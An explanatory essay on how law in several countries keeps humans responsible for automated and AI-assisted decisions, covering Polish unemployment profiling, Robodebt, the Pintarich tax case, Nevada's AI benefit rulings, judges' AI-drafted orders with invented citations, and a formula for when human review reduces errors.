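Since 2013, doctors and hospitals in Poland have used an automated check of patients' health insurance before each visit. The check made thousands of mistakes that harmed patients, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). A person is either insured or not, so an official would have had no discretion. The government responded by letting patients whom the system shows as uninsured see a doctor if they sign a statement disputing the result. They then have two weeks to send proof. This works well in most cases, partly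 because patients get treatment before any argument about the records. It works less well for people without the national identity number that the system relies on, such as some migrants. In 2018, staff refused to treat a Romani woman's ill daughter after an error in the system.

Legislators can also turn a discretionary decision into a rule-bound one. If the town's hardship clause became a waiver for everyone with an income below €1,000 a month, software could apply it. Drivers would know in advance whether they qualified, and nobody would depend on a particular official's sympathy. But a driver who earned €1,050 would have to pay even if they had spent the afternoon in an ambulance. A government that wants to automate more has a reason to write such laws. Austria may also widen the scope for automation, as a ministerial draft published by the Austrian Parliament (2026) would allow fully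 automated written decisions.

Section 35a covers only acts issued entirely by a machine. If a program recommends refusing the waiver and an official signs the refusal, the section does not apply, however briefly the official looked at the driver's letter. German law separately requires officials to exercise the discretion they have, but the driver would need some evidence that the official had failed to do so.

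### A person on appeal in France

In 2018 the French parliament amended the 1978 data law to let public authorities make individual decisions based solely on an algorithm. Opponents challenged the change before the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether French laws comply with the constitution. They argued that an authority that relies on an algorithm alone gives up its power to assess individual situations. They also argued that if the algorithm learns and revises its own rules, the authority cannot know which rules it has applied.

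In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018) upheld the amendment. It reasoned that the software would assess people by rules and criteria that the controller had set in advance, and that the authority could still apply only the law in force. It also relied on three conditions for automated decisions.

The first is openness. The authority must state in the decision that an algorithm produced it and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features to the person concerned. If it cannot explain them without revealing a protected secret, it may not let the algorithm decide alone. This is stricter than the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, which lets a regulator or court decide how much of a trade secret the applicant may see. The French rule gives authorities a good reason not to buy software whose supplier insists on secrecy.

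The person must also be able to appeal within the administration, and whoever handles the appeal may not rely only on the algorithm. If the appeal fails, the person can go to court, where the judge can demand the algorithm's characteristics. An algorithm may not decide alone if it processes sensitive data.

The controller must also understand the processing and any changes to it well enough to explain to people, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the software treated their case. Forteza (2018), the member of parliament responsible for the bill, proposed this wording in *Amendement n° CL237*. The Conseil concluded from this duty that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's control and validation.

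Suppose a city uses software to allocate nursery places, and the program adjusts its weights every night based on that day's applications. A family refused on Wednesday may have faced different rules from a family accepted on Monday, although nobody at the city approved the change. The decision prohibits this. It would allow the city to retrain the program once a year, test the new version and approve it before use. The decision therefore does not ban machine learning itself, but even an approved model may fail the legal test if nobody can explain in detail how it treated a particular family.

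None of the French conditions excludes discretionary decisions. A French authority could in principle automate the hardship waiver if it first translated "undue hardship" into fixed criteria. The driver whose father collapsed would then have to appeal before anyone considered her story, and, as with any right of review, no one would examine refusals that went uncontested. A German authority could not automate the waiver unless the legislature changed the law. Without that change, its officials would have to look at every case, but they would have less time for each, so their reviews might be worse.

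France does better than Germany on decisions that a person makes with a machine's help. According to Vie publique, duties from a 2016 law apply whenever an authority uses an algorithm to make or help make an individual decision, so an authority cannot avoid them by having a clerk confirm the result.

### The Polish clerks who could change the score

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles" that determined what help they could get. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the software scored answers to 24 questions to calculate each person's "distance from the labour market" and "job readiness". It took eight of the answers, including age, sex and work experience, from existing records, and a clerk entered the others during an interview.

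People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. The third profile was for people the program rated least employable, and in practice most of them got no support, because job centres rarely ran the special programmes meant for them. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Anyone who refused to be profiled lost their registration as unemployed for 120 days after the first refusal.

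Legally, the program only made a recommendation, and the clerk took the final decision. According to ministry figures, clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Later research found a somewhat higher share, though still below 4%. Yet 49.3% of the clerks had changed a profile at least once, so unfamiliarity with the option cannot be the main reason changes were rare.

Changing a profile took more time and effort than accepting it. Clerks had to type a justification for any change, which the ministry could check later, but they could accept a profile without giving a reason. The software also displayed a highlighted warning that it recorded every change. The ministry's handbook suggested changing the result when a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers, which made the option look more like a defence against dishonesty than a way to correct the program.

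The clerks also had little time. In 2014 each clerk was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. That December, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Clerks sometimes shared an office or an open-plan room with colleagues, where an unemployed person might well hesitate to talk about an illness or a criminal record.

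Clerks in Poland had more influence on the result than their low override rate suggests, because they also decided how to record the answers. For example, the 22 possible answers to a question about what made it difficult for the person to find work did not include homelessness. Some clerks ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead, and some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile regardless of the score. The person could not see the list of answers or check what the clerk had ticked.

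A clerk could therefore steer the outcome without overriding the program or writing a justification. This may have helped some people, as HIIG reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. Others treated the program as one part of a broader assessment, and many believed the computer made the final decision. The ministry had introduced the system partly to make assessments uniform, but what happened to an unemployed person still depended on the clerk.

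The clerks could not change the formula itself. Internal ministry documents show that officials calibrated it to put chosen proportions of people into each profile, rather than basing it on estimates of what individuals needed. The ministry also kept the scoring rules secret until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016.

The scheme ended for reasons that had little to do with the clerks. Poland's human rights commissioner challenged it before the Constitutional Tribunal, partly because people could not appeal against their profile. In the Tribunal's *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the judges accepted the lack of a separate appeal. But they struck down the provision that let the minister set profiling rules by regulation, because the use of people's data needed a proper basis in an act of parliament. The government had 12 months before the provision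 lapsed. In a related decision, the Tribunal told lawmakers that the procedure for assigning profiles also had gaps.

The government chose to abolish profiling in June 2019, although parliament could have fixed the law and kept the program. The government's explanatory note to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, gave practical reasons as well as legal ones. In a 2016 survey of 327 job centres, 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and 54.1% said the system was too inflexible. State auditors reported that in most of the job centres they inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions. After the change, job centres could offer anyone any form of help the law provided.

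The German limit on full automation would not have prevented this scheme, because a clerk formally made each decision. The French duty to disclose how an algorithm works would have helped more. An unemployed man who knew that the program had counted his willingness to move to another town could at least have told the clerk that he had misunderstood the question.

### A tax letter that nobody had decided to send

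In Poland, the clerk's confirmation was enough to make the result an official decision. An Australian court had to decide whether a letter from a government office counted as a decision if no official had made up their mind.

The journal article *‘It is a bad look’* describes a taxpayer named Pintarich who owed the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) about A$1.1 million, including some A$300,000 in interest. He asked the ATO to cancel the interest. In December 2014 he received a computer-generated letter, with the deputy commissioner's name printed at the bottom, that appeared to accept about A$839,000 as full payment. He paid that amount in January.

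According to Primerus, the officer responsible had entered information into a template for bulk letters and had not read the letter before it went out. He could not explain how the crucial words got into it. He told the taxpayer that the ATO was still considering the request, and in May 2016 the ATO refused to cancel all of the interest.

Pintarich argued that the ATO had already used its power to cancel the interest when it sent the letter and could not decide again. The first judge ruled against him, finding no sign of the deliberation, assessment or analysis that a decision requires from the authorised officer, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018). Two of the three appeal judges also sided with the ATO in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning of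 a decision must adapt to automation. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

The ruling has some merit, because if every letter bound the office, a faulty template could cancel large debts that no official had meant to cancel. But Pintarich bore the cost of a mistake he could not have prevented. The ATO had designed the template, and its officer could have read the letter before it was sent.

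The requirement that a human mind lie behind every decision protected the tax office here, although it sounds like a protection for citizens. The Australian Lawyers Alliance's *Computer-generated letters and the law* (2019) warns that people who receive such a letter will naturally assume that it contains the ATO's decision. They cannot check, because only the office knows what its staff considered before the letter went out. The Uber drivers had the same problem of proof, but the appeal judges in Amsterdam expected the company to produce the evidence.

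If an unfavourable letter is not a decision, the recipient may have nothing to challenge in court and must first get the office to make a real one. The Tax Institute's commentator considered the legal debate interesting but "practically of no help in the administration of a modern taxation system".

The same requirement can work in favour of people who challenge a decision. In *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian minister had to consider written representations in a dispute about developing land that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred, but he relied on a summary of the representations. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) quotes Justice Burchett, who held that a minister may use assistance but must "apply his own mind to the issues". Justice Kiefel added that a minister who reads only a summary considers someone else's view of the representations. The challengers won because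 the minister's failure to consider the representations himself made his decision unlawful, whereas in *Pintarich* the lack of human thought meant that the taxpayer had no decision to rely on.

*Tickner* seems to make it risky for a minister to rely on an AI summary where a statute demands personal consideration. It goes further than the British duty to make reasonable inquiries, which generally lets officials work from summaries. But Pasquale thinks it would be excessive to require a minister to read every page of the submissions in a later Australian case, which ran to more than 700 pages. He would require the minister to personally consider the arguments that could decide the case, and suggests that parliament appoint more decision-makers if there are too many cases for ministers to do this.

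### Deeming a computer's output to be an official's decision

Other Australian statutes avoid the problem in *Pintarich* by treating a computer's output as an official's decision. Under social security law, for example, the head of the responsible department can arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and each decision legally counts as the department head's own.

If a computer approves a citizen's benefit, the citizen can therefore rely on the approval, and if it refuses, the citizen has a decision to appeal. Both outcomes leave the citizen better off than Pintarich was. But the law attributes the decision to someone who may never have heard of the applicant, and the applicant would struggle to object that nobody considered the case, since the statute allows that. The protection depends on the appeal, as it does in France, but a deeming rule does not by itself require the office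 to disclose how the program works or bar it from using sensitive data.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an office removes human checks. The welfare agency had long compared the income that benefit recipients reported with their tax records, and staff investigated discrepancies before claiming money back. Under Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the agency largely stopped investigating. Software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result. People who disagreed had to show what they had earned each fortnight, sometimes years earlier.

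Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging spread her A$26,000 over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have undeclared earnings while she was claiming benefits. She had to find her old payslips or repay money she did not owe.

In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way had no proper basis. In 2021 a judge approved a settlement with the victims and said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

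An employee who had asked the woman's former employer for her payslips would have noticed that her job ended in June. But an employee told to average her income would have made the same mistake as the software, though more slowly. People had chosen that method and kept using it. The agency's main error was to stop finding out the facts before it demanded money. A rule like section 35a would not necessarily have prevented this either, because working out a debt from someone's earnings is mostly arithmetic and leaves an official little discretion.

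### Five minutes for a ruling in Nevada

The American state of Nevada has kept an official in its rulings on disputed unemployment benefits but planned to leave that person much less to do. Pasquale reports that the state's employment department announced it would use a Google AI service for these rulings. The tool analyses the hearing transcript and the evidence, and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee reviews the recommendation and, if they agree, signs and issues the ruling. If they disagree, they revise the document and the department investigates the discrepancy.

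The department wanted to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. This target suggests how much review the department had in mind, although it doesn't measure how long referees actually spend. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so the transcript of an hour-long hearing would contain about 9,000 words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 36 minutes to read it. A referee who conducted the hearing may remember it well enough to skip most of the transcript, but five minutes still allows little more than reading the draft and checking one or two disputed facts.

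As in Poland, agreeing is easier than disagreeing. A referee can finish a case by signing the ruling, while correcting it takes extra work and leads to an investigation. The investigations could improve the tool, and the department needs some way to learn about its mistakes. But referees may come to see them as scrutiny of their own work. The department could reduce this imbalance by also investigating a random sample of the rulings that referees sign unchanged.

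Mistakes in these rulings could be hard to undo. Suppose a supermarket worker says at the hearing that her manager told her not to come back, and the manager says that she resigned. The draft accepts the manager's version because of an error in the transcript, and the referee signs it. According to experts whom Pasquale cites, a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's, so the error would probably stand. Courts defer to referees on such questions because they assume that a person has weighed the evidence, but they would be deferring to the software if it had done the weighing.

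American law would give the worker fewer grounds for a challenge than Australian law. Pasquale notes that American courts emphasise whether an agency can explain its action, while the Australian cases are about whether the decision-maker considered the arguments. Written reasons used to be fairly good evidence of that, since someone had to work through the case to produce them, but a language model can now produce plausible reasons for almost any result. In Britain and Australia, people may also be able to challenge a decision if the official relied too heavily on technology and failed to exercise discretion, but American law has no equivalent doctrine. Pasquale therefore argues that in many cases officials should have to respond to people's arguments themselves rather than delegate the reasoning to AI.

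This would take time, and delay also harms people. A worker without an income may prefer a ruling this week that is probably right to a more careful one in three months. The legal scholar Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale quotes, argues that rubber-stamping can sometimes be justified because it lets overworked officials reach decent decisions at a tolerable cost. That defence depends on how good the recommendations are, so an office that relies on it should be able to show how often they are wrong.

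Samaha has also considered "thoughtfulness audits" to check whether officials think about what they sign, but doubts that auditors could easily define rubber-stamping or prove it. Nevada could begin with simpler records of how long each referee had the file open, which evidence they looked at, and how often they changed the draft. The Polish figures are a reason to interpret the number of changes carefully, since a clerk who never changed a profile might have been ticking the answers that led to the result the clerk wanted.

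## Courts and the laws that reserve judgment for judges

Nevada's referees do much the same work as judges, but lawmakers have usually protected courts more strictly than government offices. France's stricter rule for courts dates from 1978 and is now Article 47 of its data law. If a court decision involves assessing someone's behaviour, Article 47 forbids the court to base it on automated processing of personal data meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality.

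In France, a judge deciding whether to release a man before trial may not base the decision on a program's rating of how reliable he is. Some American courts allow more. Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing, as long as it remains an aid and they keep full discretion. *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), a ruling by Colombia's Corte Constitucional, recounts the Wisconsin case.

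The French rule, which Parliament passed decades before software could write a judgment, doesn't cover most of what judges now use AI for. It doesn't apply to a dispute about the meaning of a contract if the court doesn't have to assess anyone's behaviour. It also doesn't stop judges from using software to find precedents, summarise a file or draft reasons, because these tools are not meant to evaluate anyone's personality. A chatbot that drafts the reasons for a prison sentence may well write that the defendant lacks insight into the offence. That is a judgement of character, but the court could reply that nobody built the program to judge character.

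### Newer rules in Italy, Colombia and the EU

Italy has a much broader rule. The Italian Parliament's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), a general law on AI, took effect on 10 October 2025. Article 15 applies to both civil and criminal cases. When courts use AI, the *magistrato* (a judge or prosecutor) must still make every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings.

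The Italian rule is, however, weaker than the French one in one respect. France keeps certain material out of the judge's reasoning, while Italy lets judges see whatever the software produces and requires only that they make the decision themselves. *Intelligenza artificiale e processo* points out that the reservation does not cover police work. It adds that Italy still needs rules on how parties can contest AI's contribution to a case and on how judges write their rulings.

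Italy's judicial council, the CSM, has tried to fill in some of the law's detail. Its *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025) appeared two days before the law took effect and lists transparency and the judge's autonomy in deciding among its principles. In July 2026 the council opened the way to experiments in which AI processes documents from court cases. It distinguished between reconstructing a file's contents and evaluating them.

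Colombia's rule comes from a dispute about medical costs. A health insurer was charging a single mother in extreme poverty part of the cost of treating her autistic son. She won, and in January 2023 an appeal judge upheld the ruling in a judgment that included answers from ChatGPT 3.5. The Constitutional Court took up the case partly to find out whether a judge or a machine had decided it.

On 2 August 2024 the Court held that the judge, not ChatGPT, had decided the case. In the judgment, the judge first stated a thesis, then set out the constitutional provisions and a precedent with matching facts, and concluded that the charges kept the boy from getting care. The judge introduced the questions to ChatGPT and copied in its answers only after reaching that conclusion. The Court therefore found no breach of the mother's right to a fair procedure, although it criticised the judge for not being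 fully transparent or responsible in using the tool.

Even so, the Court's general rule bars judges from letting AI replace them in interpreting facts and evidence, making decisions, or giving reasons for them. They may use it for administration, managing documents, and correcting or summarising texts. Judges who use AI must check the information it provides and disclose what they used it for, how extensively, and where the results appear in the ruling.

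But the Court inferred when the judge had used ChatGPT from the order of the paragraphs. Judges don't necessarily set out their reasons in the order they thought of them. A judge who had asked the chatbot first and then agreed with it could have written the same text.

Under recital 61 of the EU's AI Act, AI can support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, and the final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals create no duties of their own, but the Act's binding rules treat AI that helps courts research and interpret facts and law as high-risk, so from December 2027 a court that uses it will have to assign people to oversee it. The recital refers only to "final" decision-making, which leaves open how much of the earlier work software may do.

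### The constitutional grounds

The Colombian ruling relies partly on the right to a "natural judge", meaning the judge whom the law designated before the case arose. This right prevents a government from choosing a friendly judge once it knows who is on trial. The parties also know who will decide, so they can ask for someone else if that judge is related to their opponent. If a chatbot decides the case, no law has appointed it, and the parties can't object to it unless they know about it.

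Judges must also be independent. Article 101 of Italy's constitution makes them subject only to the law. De Robbio (2026), in *L'intelligenza artificiale e il lavoro del giudice*, calls Law 132 a new test for that article and lists legal research and AI-run databases among the risks to independence. If a company's software puts the same line of cases at the top of every search, it can influence thousands of rulings without anyone ordering a judge to do anything. De Robbio also warns about combining AI with pressure on judges to produce more.

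Because judges must give reasons, the losing side learns what it can appeal against, and the judge has to check that the conclusion follows from the evidence. If a model writes the reasons for a result that the judge reached on other grounds, the loser has to appeal against an argument that may not have persuaded anyone.

Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks who should answer for mistakes in an AI-drafted judgment, the judge who signs it or whoever created the program. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate in a letter that its interim guidance holds judges and staff accountable for all work they do with AI.

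These grounds differ in how much they demand of a judge. A signature is enough to establish who is responsible. It also formally satisfies the right to a natural judge, since the designated judge issued the ruling. But a judge who signs without thinking is not independent of the software and has not really given reasons.

### Two American judges and their withdrawn orders

In the summer of 2025, two U.S. federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out errors that AI had introduced. Between them, the orders misquoted state law and attributed invented quotes to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

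In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals issued an opinion in a securities case on 30 June. Defence lawyers reported apparent mistakes in it on 22 July. In a letter that October, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone. Neals had a policy against this but had only communicated it orally at the time.

The Mississippi case had larger consequences. On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case. The order also attributed to the law four phrases it does not contain, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. It stated without evidence that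 the law had already led three colleges or universities to cancel programmes.

Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant". Both judges said that an early draft was entered on the public docket without the usual review. If so, an order blocking a state law took effect before the judge had finished checking it. A court order binds the parties even if the judge has not read it properly, whereas the Australian tax office was not bound by its letter to Pintarich because no official had made up their mind.

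Wingate described the errors as a failure to confirm certain information rather than errors in "core legal reasoning". This plays down what went wrong, because the invented declarations were evidence and the cancelled programmes were a fact about the harm the law was doing. Italian law reserves the assessment of evidence and facts for the judge, as well as the legal reasoning.

The corrected order still cited a case that does not exist. When Mississippi appealed a later injunction to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. On 22 October 2026 the panel threw out the injunction and ordered the case reassigned from Wingate to another judge. It objected both to the fabrications and to his reading of Supreme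 Court precedent. The state can enforce its law again while the case continues, as Arrington (2026) notes in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*.

The panel did not sanction Wingate, although courts can fine lawyers who file invented citations. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned both judges, accepted that their staff's conduct helped explain the errors but thought it ultimately didn't matter. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he argued that a lawyer cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal.

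### How many judges use AI

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 American federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, just over 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by document review, at 15.5%. These shares are rough because judges with strong views on AI may have been more or less likely to reply.

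About a third of the judges allowed their staff to use AI, 17.6% discouraged it without prohibiting it, 20.4% formally prohibited it, and 24.1% had no official policy. Nearly half said court administrators had not offered them any training. A ban does not always work, as the case of Neals's intern shows. Judge Goddard, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, points out that new assistants may have learned to write with AI and may assume it is fine in chambers too.

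Some judges use AI for much more than research. Goddard uses it for tasks including first drafts of orders. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, sometimes has AI draft a ruling after deciding the case. Others are trying it for procedural histories, jury instructions and questions to ask at hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). One judge used it during a hearing to look up a point that had just come up.

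### Where the deciding happens

In a hypothetical case, a tenant sues a landlord for failing to deal with mould that made her child ill. The judge would need 30 hours to read the 900-page file at two minutes a page, so a model condenses it to six pages, which take 12 minutes. According to the summary, the parties disagree about when the landlord learned of the mould. The judge finds that the tenant has not proved her version and decides for the landlord. The model then drafts ten pages of reasons, and the judge corrects two sentences and signs.

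In an email on page 640, the landlord's plumber warned about the mould a year before the child fell ill. The model left the email out because it looked like routine correspondence about a boiler.

The judge chose the outcome freely, and no software recommended it. But the model had already settled the disputed fact by selecting what the judge would see. Under the Italian rule, the judge, not the model, should have assessed this evidence. The Colombian rule is harder to apply, because it permits summaries but forbids judges to let AI interpret the evidence. The CSM's distinction between reconstructing a file and evaluating it has the same difficulty, since nobody can reduce 900 pages to six without judging which pages matter.

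Judges sometimes change their minds while writing their reasons, when they find that they can't explain away an awkward document or that a precedent doesn't fit. The judge in the mould case might have found the email while looking for a page to cite. If a model drafts the reasons, the judge may never notice such a problem, because the model can usually write something fluent about it. This can happen even if the judge decides before the model drafts, which seems the safer order. Rodriguez works this way, and the Colombian court thought the judge in the ChatGPT case had too.

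Reserving judgment for judges has never guaranteed that they read everything. Judges have long let law clerks summarise files and draft opinions, and the tenant would also have lost if a clerk had missed the email. A good model may well miss less than a tired clerk. But a judge can ask a clerk what they left out and why, and a clerk's blind spots affect only one judge's cases. If hundreds of judges use the same model, a tendency to treat plumbers' emails as routine affects tenants in all their courts.

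To remedy the problem in the mould case, the judge could ask each side to name the ten pages it considers most important, then read those 20 pages in full before looking at any summary or draft. This would take only 40 minutes. It would work less well for a tenant without a lawyer, who might not realise that the email matters.

### Arbitration by agreement

Companies can agree to let a private arbitrator, rather than a court, decide a dispute and issue an award that binds them. Since they also choose the procedure, they can agree to let AI prepare the award. The American Arbitration Association has offered this since November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Gowling WLG, a law firm, describes it as the first time a major arbitration body has let parties choose an AI arbitrator.

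According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the parties submit their claims and evidence, and the AI summarises them. Each party then checks that the summary of its submissions is accurate. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the record. A specially trained human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final award.

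Checking the summary would have helped the tenant in the mould case. She would have noticed that the email was missing, while the judge had no reason to look for it. Courts could, in principle, adopt the same step.

The human review is harder to assess. According to the AAA, an experienced arbitrator checks every output for "logic, fairness, and legal soundness" and is responsible for finding and correcting any mistakes. But a logical draft can still rest on a misread invoice, and in its explanation the AAA does not specify whether the arbitrator must read the original documents, how long a review takes or how often arbitrators change the result. It reports that disputes in early tests were resolved 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but these figures don't measure how carefully arbitrators reviewed the drafts.

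The parties never see the AI's draft, so they cannot tell how much, if at all, the arbitrator changed it. The AAA may have good reason to withhold the draft, since a losing company could use any difference between it and the award to attack the result. But the AAA could publish how often its arbitrators change the winner or the sum awarded, without revealing anything about a particular dispute.

Consent makes this easier to justify than it would be in a court. Two building firms with lawyers can decide that a cheaper award is worth the risk, and if either refuses, they get an ordinary arbitrator. A criminal defendant has no such choice. The AAA plans to extend the service to other kinds of cases. If it included consumer disputes, consent could become a formality, because few people read the arbitration clause in a phone contract. Mistakes would also be hard to undo, since courts rarely reconsider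 the merits of an arbitration award.

### How anyone would find out

A signed judgment looks the same whether a person or software wrote it. In the American cases, the use of software was revealed by invented citations and parties, which the other side's lawyers had good reason to look for. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025), a post on a legal blog, advises litigants to check any ruling against them for such errors, because checking costs less than an appeal.

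A search for invented cases finds careless use of AI, but it can't detect a judge who lets a model decide a case and has a clerk check every citation. Wingate now has a second clerk review each draft and has all the cited cases printed and attached to it. Both measures help ensure that the cases exist, but neither shows that the judge weighed them. As models invent fewer cases, these searches will also find less of the careless use.

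A bill in New York has the same limit. State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced it in November 2026 and hopes to pass it in 2027, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). Under the bill, a judge who issued an order containing "fabricated legal authority" would commit misconduct. The state's judicial conduct commission would investigate whether the judge was to blame and whether the fabrication affected the outcome. This would give judges a strong reason to check citations, but it would not penalize a judge who approved an accurate AI draft without reading it.

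Disclosure is the easiest way to learn more about how judges use AI. Colombian judges must disclose how they used it, whereas the American interim guidance only recommends considering whether to do so. Disclosure lets the losing party ask the right questions on appeal. But it depends on the judge's honesty, and judges who delegate the most to AI have the strongest reason to hide it. The Colombian court could examine the use of ChatGPT because the judge had announced it. If only judges who disclose their use face scrutiny, some will keep quiet. Others may add the same sentence about AI assistance to every ruling, from which the parties would learn very little.

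Logs depend less on honesty. New York's court staff may use only approved AI tools, on court devices, and the Colombian court encouraged the judiciary to build its own platform. Systems like these could record what a judge asked and which documents the judge opened. In the mould case, a log might show 12 minutes on the summary, nine on the draft and none on the evidence. That would justify asking whether the judge had actually decided the case, but it would not prove otherwise, since the judge might have read the evidence on paper. The log would also not record the use of a chatbot on a private phone.

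Logs could also threaten the independence they are meant to protect. They would show a judge's doubts and abandoned ideas, which courts normally keep secret. A justice ministry that could read them would learn how judges were thinking about cases against the government. It would be safer for the courts to hold the logs themselves and let an appeal court open them only if a party shows specific grounds for suspicion.

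The record can also disappear. Wingate removed the first order from public view because, by his account, it would have caused confusion and people might have cited it. The docket recorded the replacement, but the Fifth Circuit found that the court had substituted a backdated version without explanation and then refused to restore the original. It considered itself "lucky" that the state had attached a copy to a later motion. A rule that courts must keep withdrawn orders available, clearly marked as withdrawn, would take almost no effort to follow.

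An appeal can correct a wrong result even if nobody discovers how it came about. But appeal courts in many countries largely accept a trial judge's findings of fact, and a bad summary distorts those findings. The tenant's appeal would succeed if her lawyer pointed to page 640 and the appeal judges were willing to look at the evidence again. Appeals also take time. In Mississippi, 15 months passed between the first order and the new judge.

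Hearings may offer a better check than any of these, because a judge's questions and mistakes can show how much the judge has read. A judge who asks the landlord in open court about the plumber's email has evidently read it, while confusing the tenant with her sister suggests that the judge has read little. Questions written by AI reveal less, but the judge still has to follow the answers. However, many civil cases never get a hearing, and courts that want to save time are likely to cut hearings first.

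## Whether human reviewers change outcomes

Whether human review improves decisions depends on how many of the software's mistakes reviewers correct and how many new ones they make. A judge's questions at a hearing can show that the judge has read the file, but not that the judge's involvement improved the decision.

### When review adds mistakes

Suppose software decides 10,000 benefit applications and gets 500 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every decision and corrects 200 of the mistakes, but also reverses 285 of the 9,500 decisions that were right. The office ends up with 585 mistakes, 85 more than if nobody had checked.

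To put this generally, let *e* be the share of decisions that the software gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. The error rate after review is then:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

In the example, *e* is 5%, *d* is 40% and *f* is 3%, which gives an error rate of 5.85%. If the reviewer wrongly reversed only 1% of the correct decisions, it would fall to 3.95%.

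Review reduces errors only if *d*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *d* is the probability that the reviewer reverses a wrong decision, *f* is the probability that the reviewer reverses a right one, and *e* is the software's error rate. If the software is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. This threshold rises to 19 times at an error rate of 5% and 99 times at 1%. A reviewer who reduces errors in an inaccurate system can therefore increase them in a more accurate one.

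Reviewers need evidence that helps them tell the software's wrong decisions from its right ones, such as a letter it never processed or a phone call to the applicant. Without such evidence, reviewers who trust the software less reverse more right decisions as well as more wrong ones.

It also helps to review only the kinds of decisions that are wrong more often. Suppose the software refused 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants, and 200 of those refusals were wrong, so *e* among refusals is 20%. A reviewer who looked only at refusals, and who still corrected 40% of wrong decisions and reversed 3% of right ones, would correct 80 mistakes and add 24. The total number of mistakes would fall from 500 to 444, with a tenth as many cases to review.

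The override rate is a poor measure of whether reviewers improve decisions. The reviewer who made decisions worse changed 4.85% of them, while the one who improved them changed 2.95%. But a very low rate limits how much good a reviewer can do. Clerks who change 0.58% of results, as in Poland, can correct at most 58 mistakes in every 10,000 results.

The formula counts all mistakes as equally bad, but they often aren't. An office might well accept some undeserved payments if that kept a few families from losing their homes.

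### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Automation bias reduces the share of errors that reviewers catch. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

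If we treat the radiologists as reviewers of the software, we can get *d* and *f* from their results. The last column shows the result of the formula for software that is wrong 30% of the time, as this software was in those 40 cases.

| Radiologists | Right answer despite a wrong suggestion (*d*) | Wrong answer despite a right suggestion (*f*) | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38.3% |
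| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 35.7% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28.7% |

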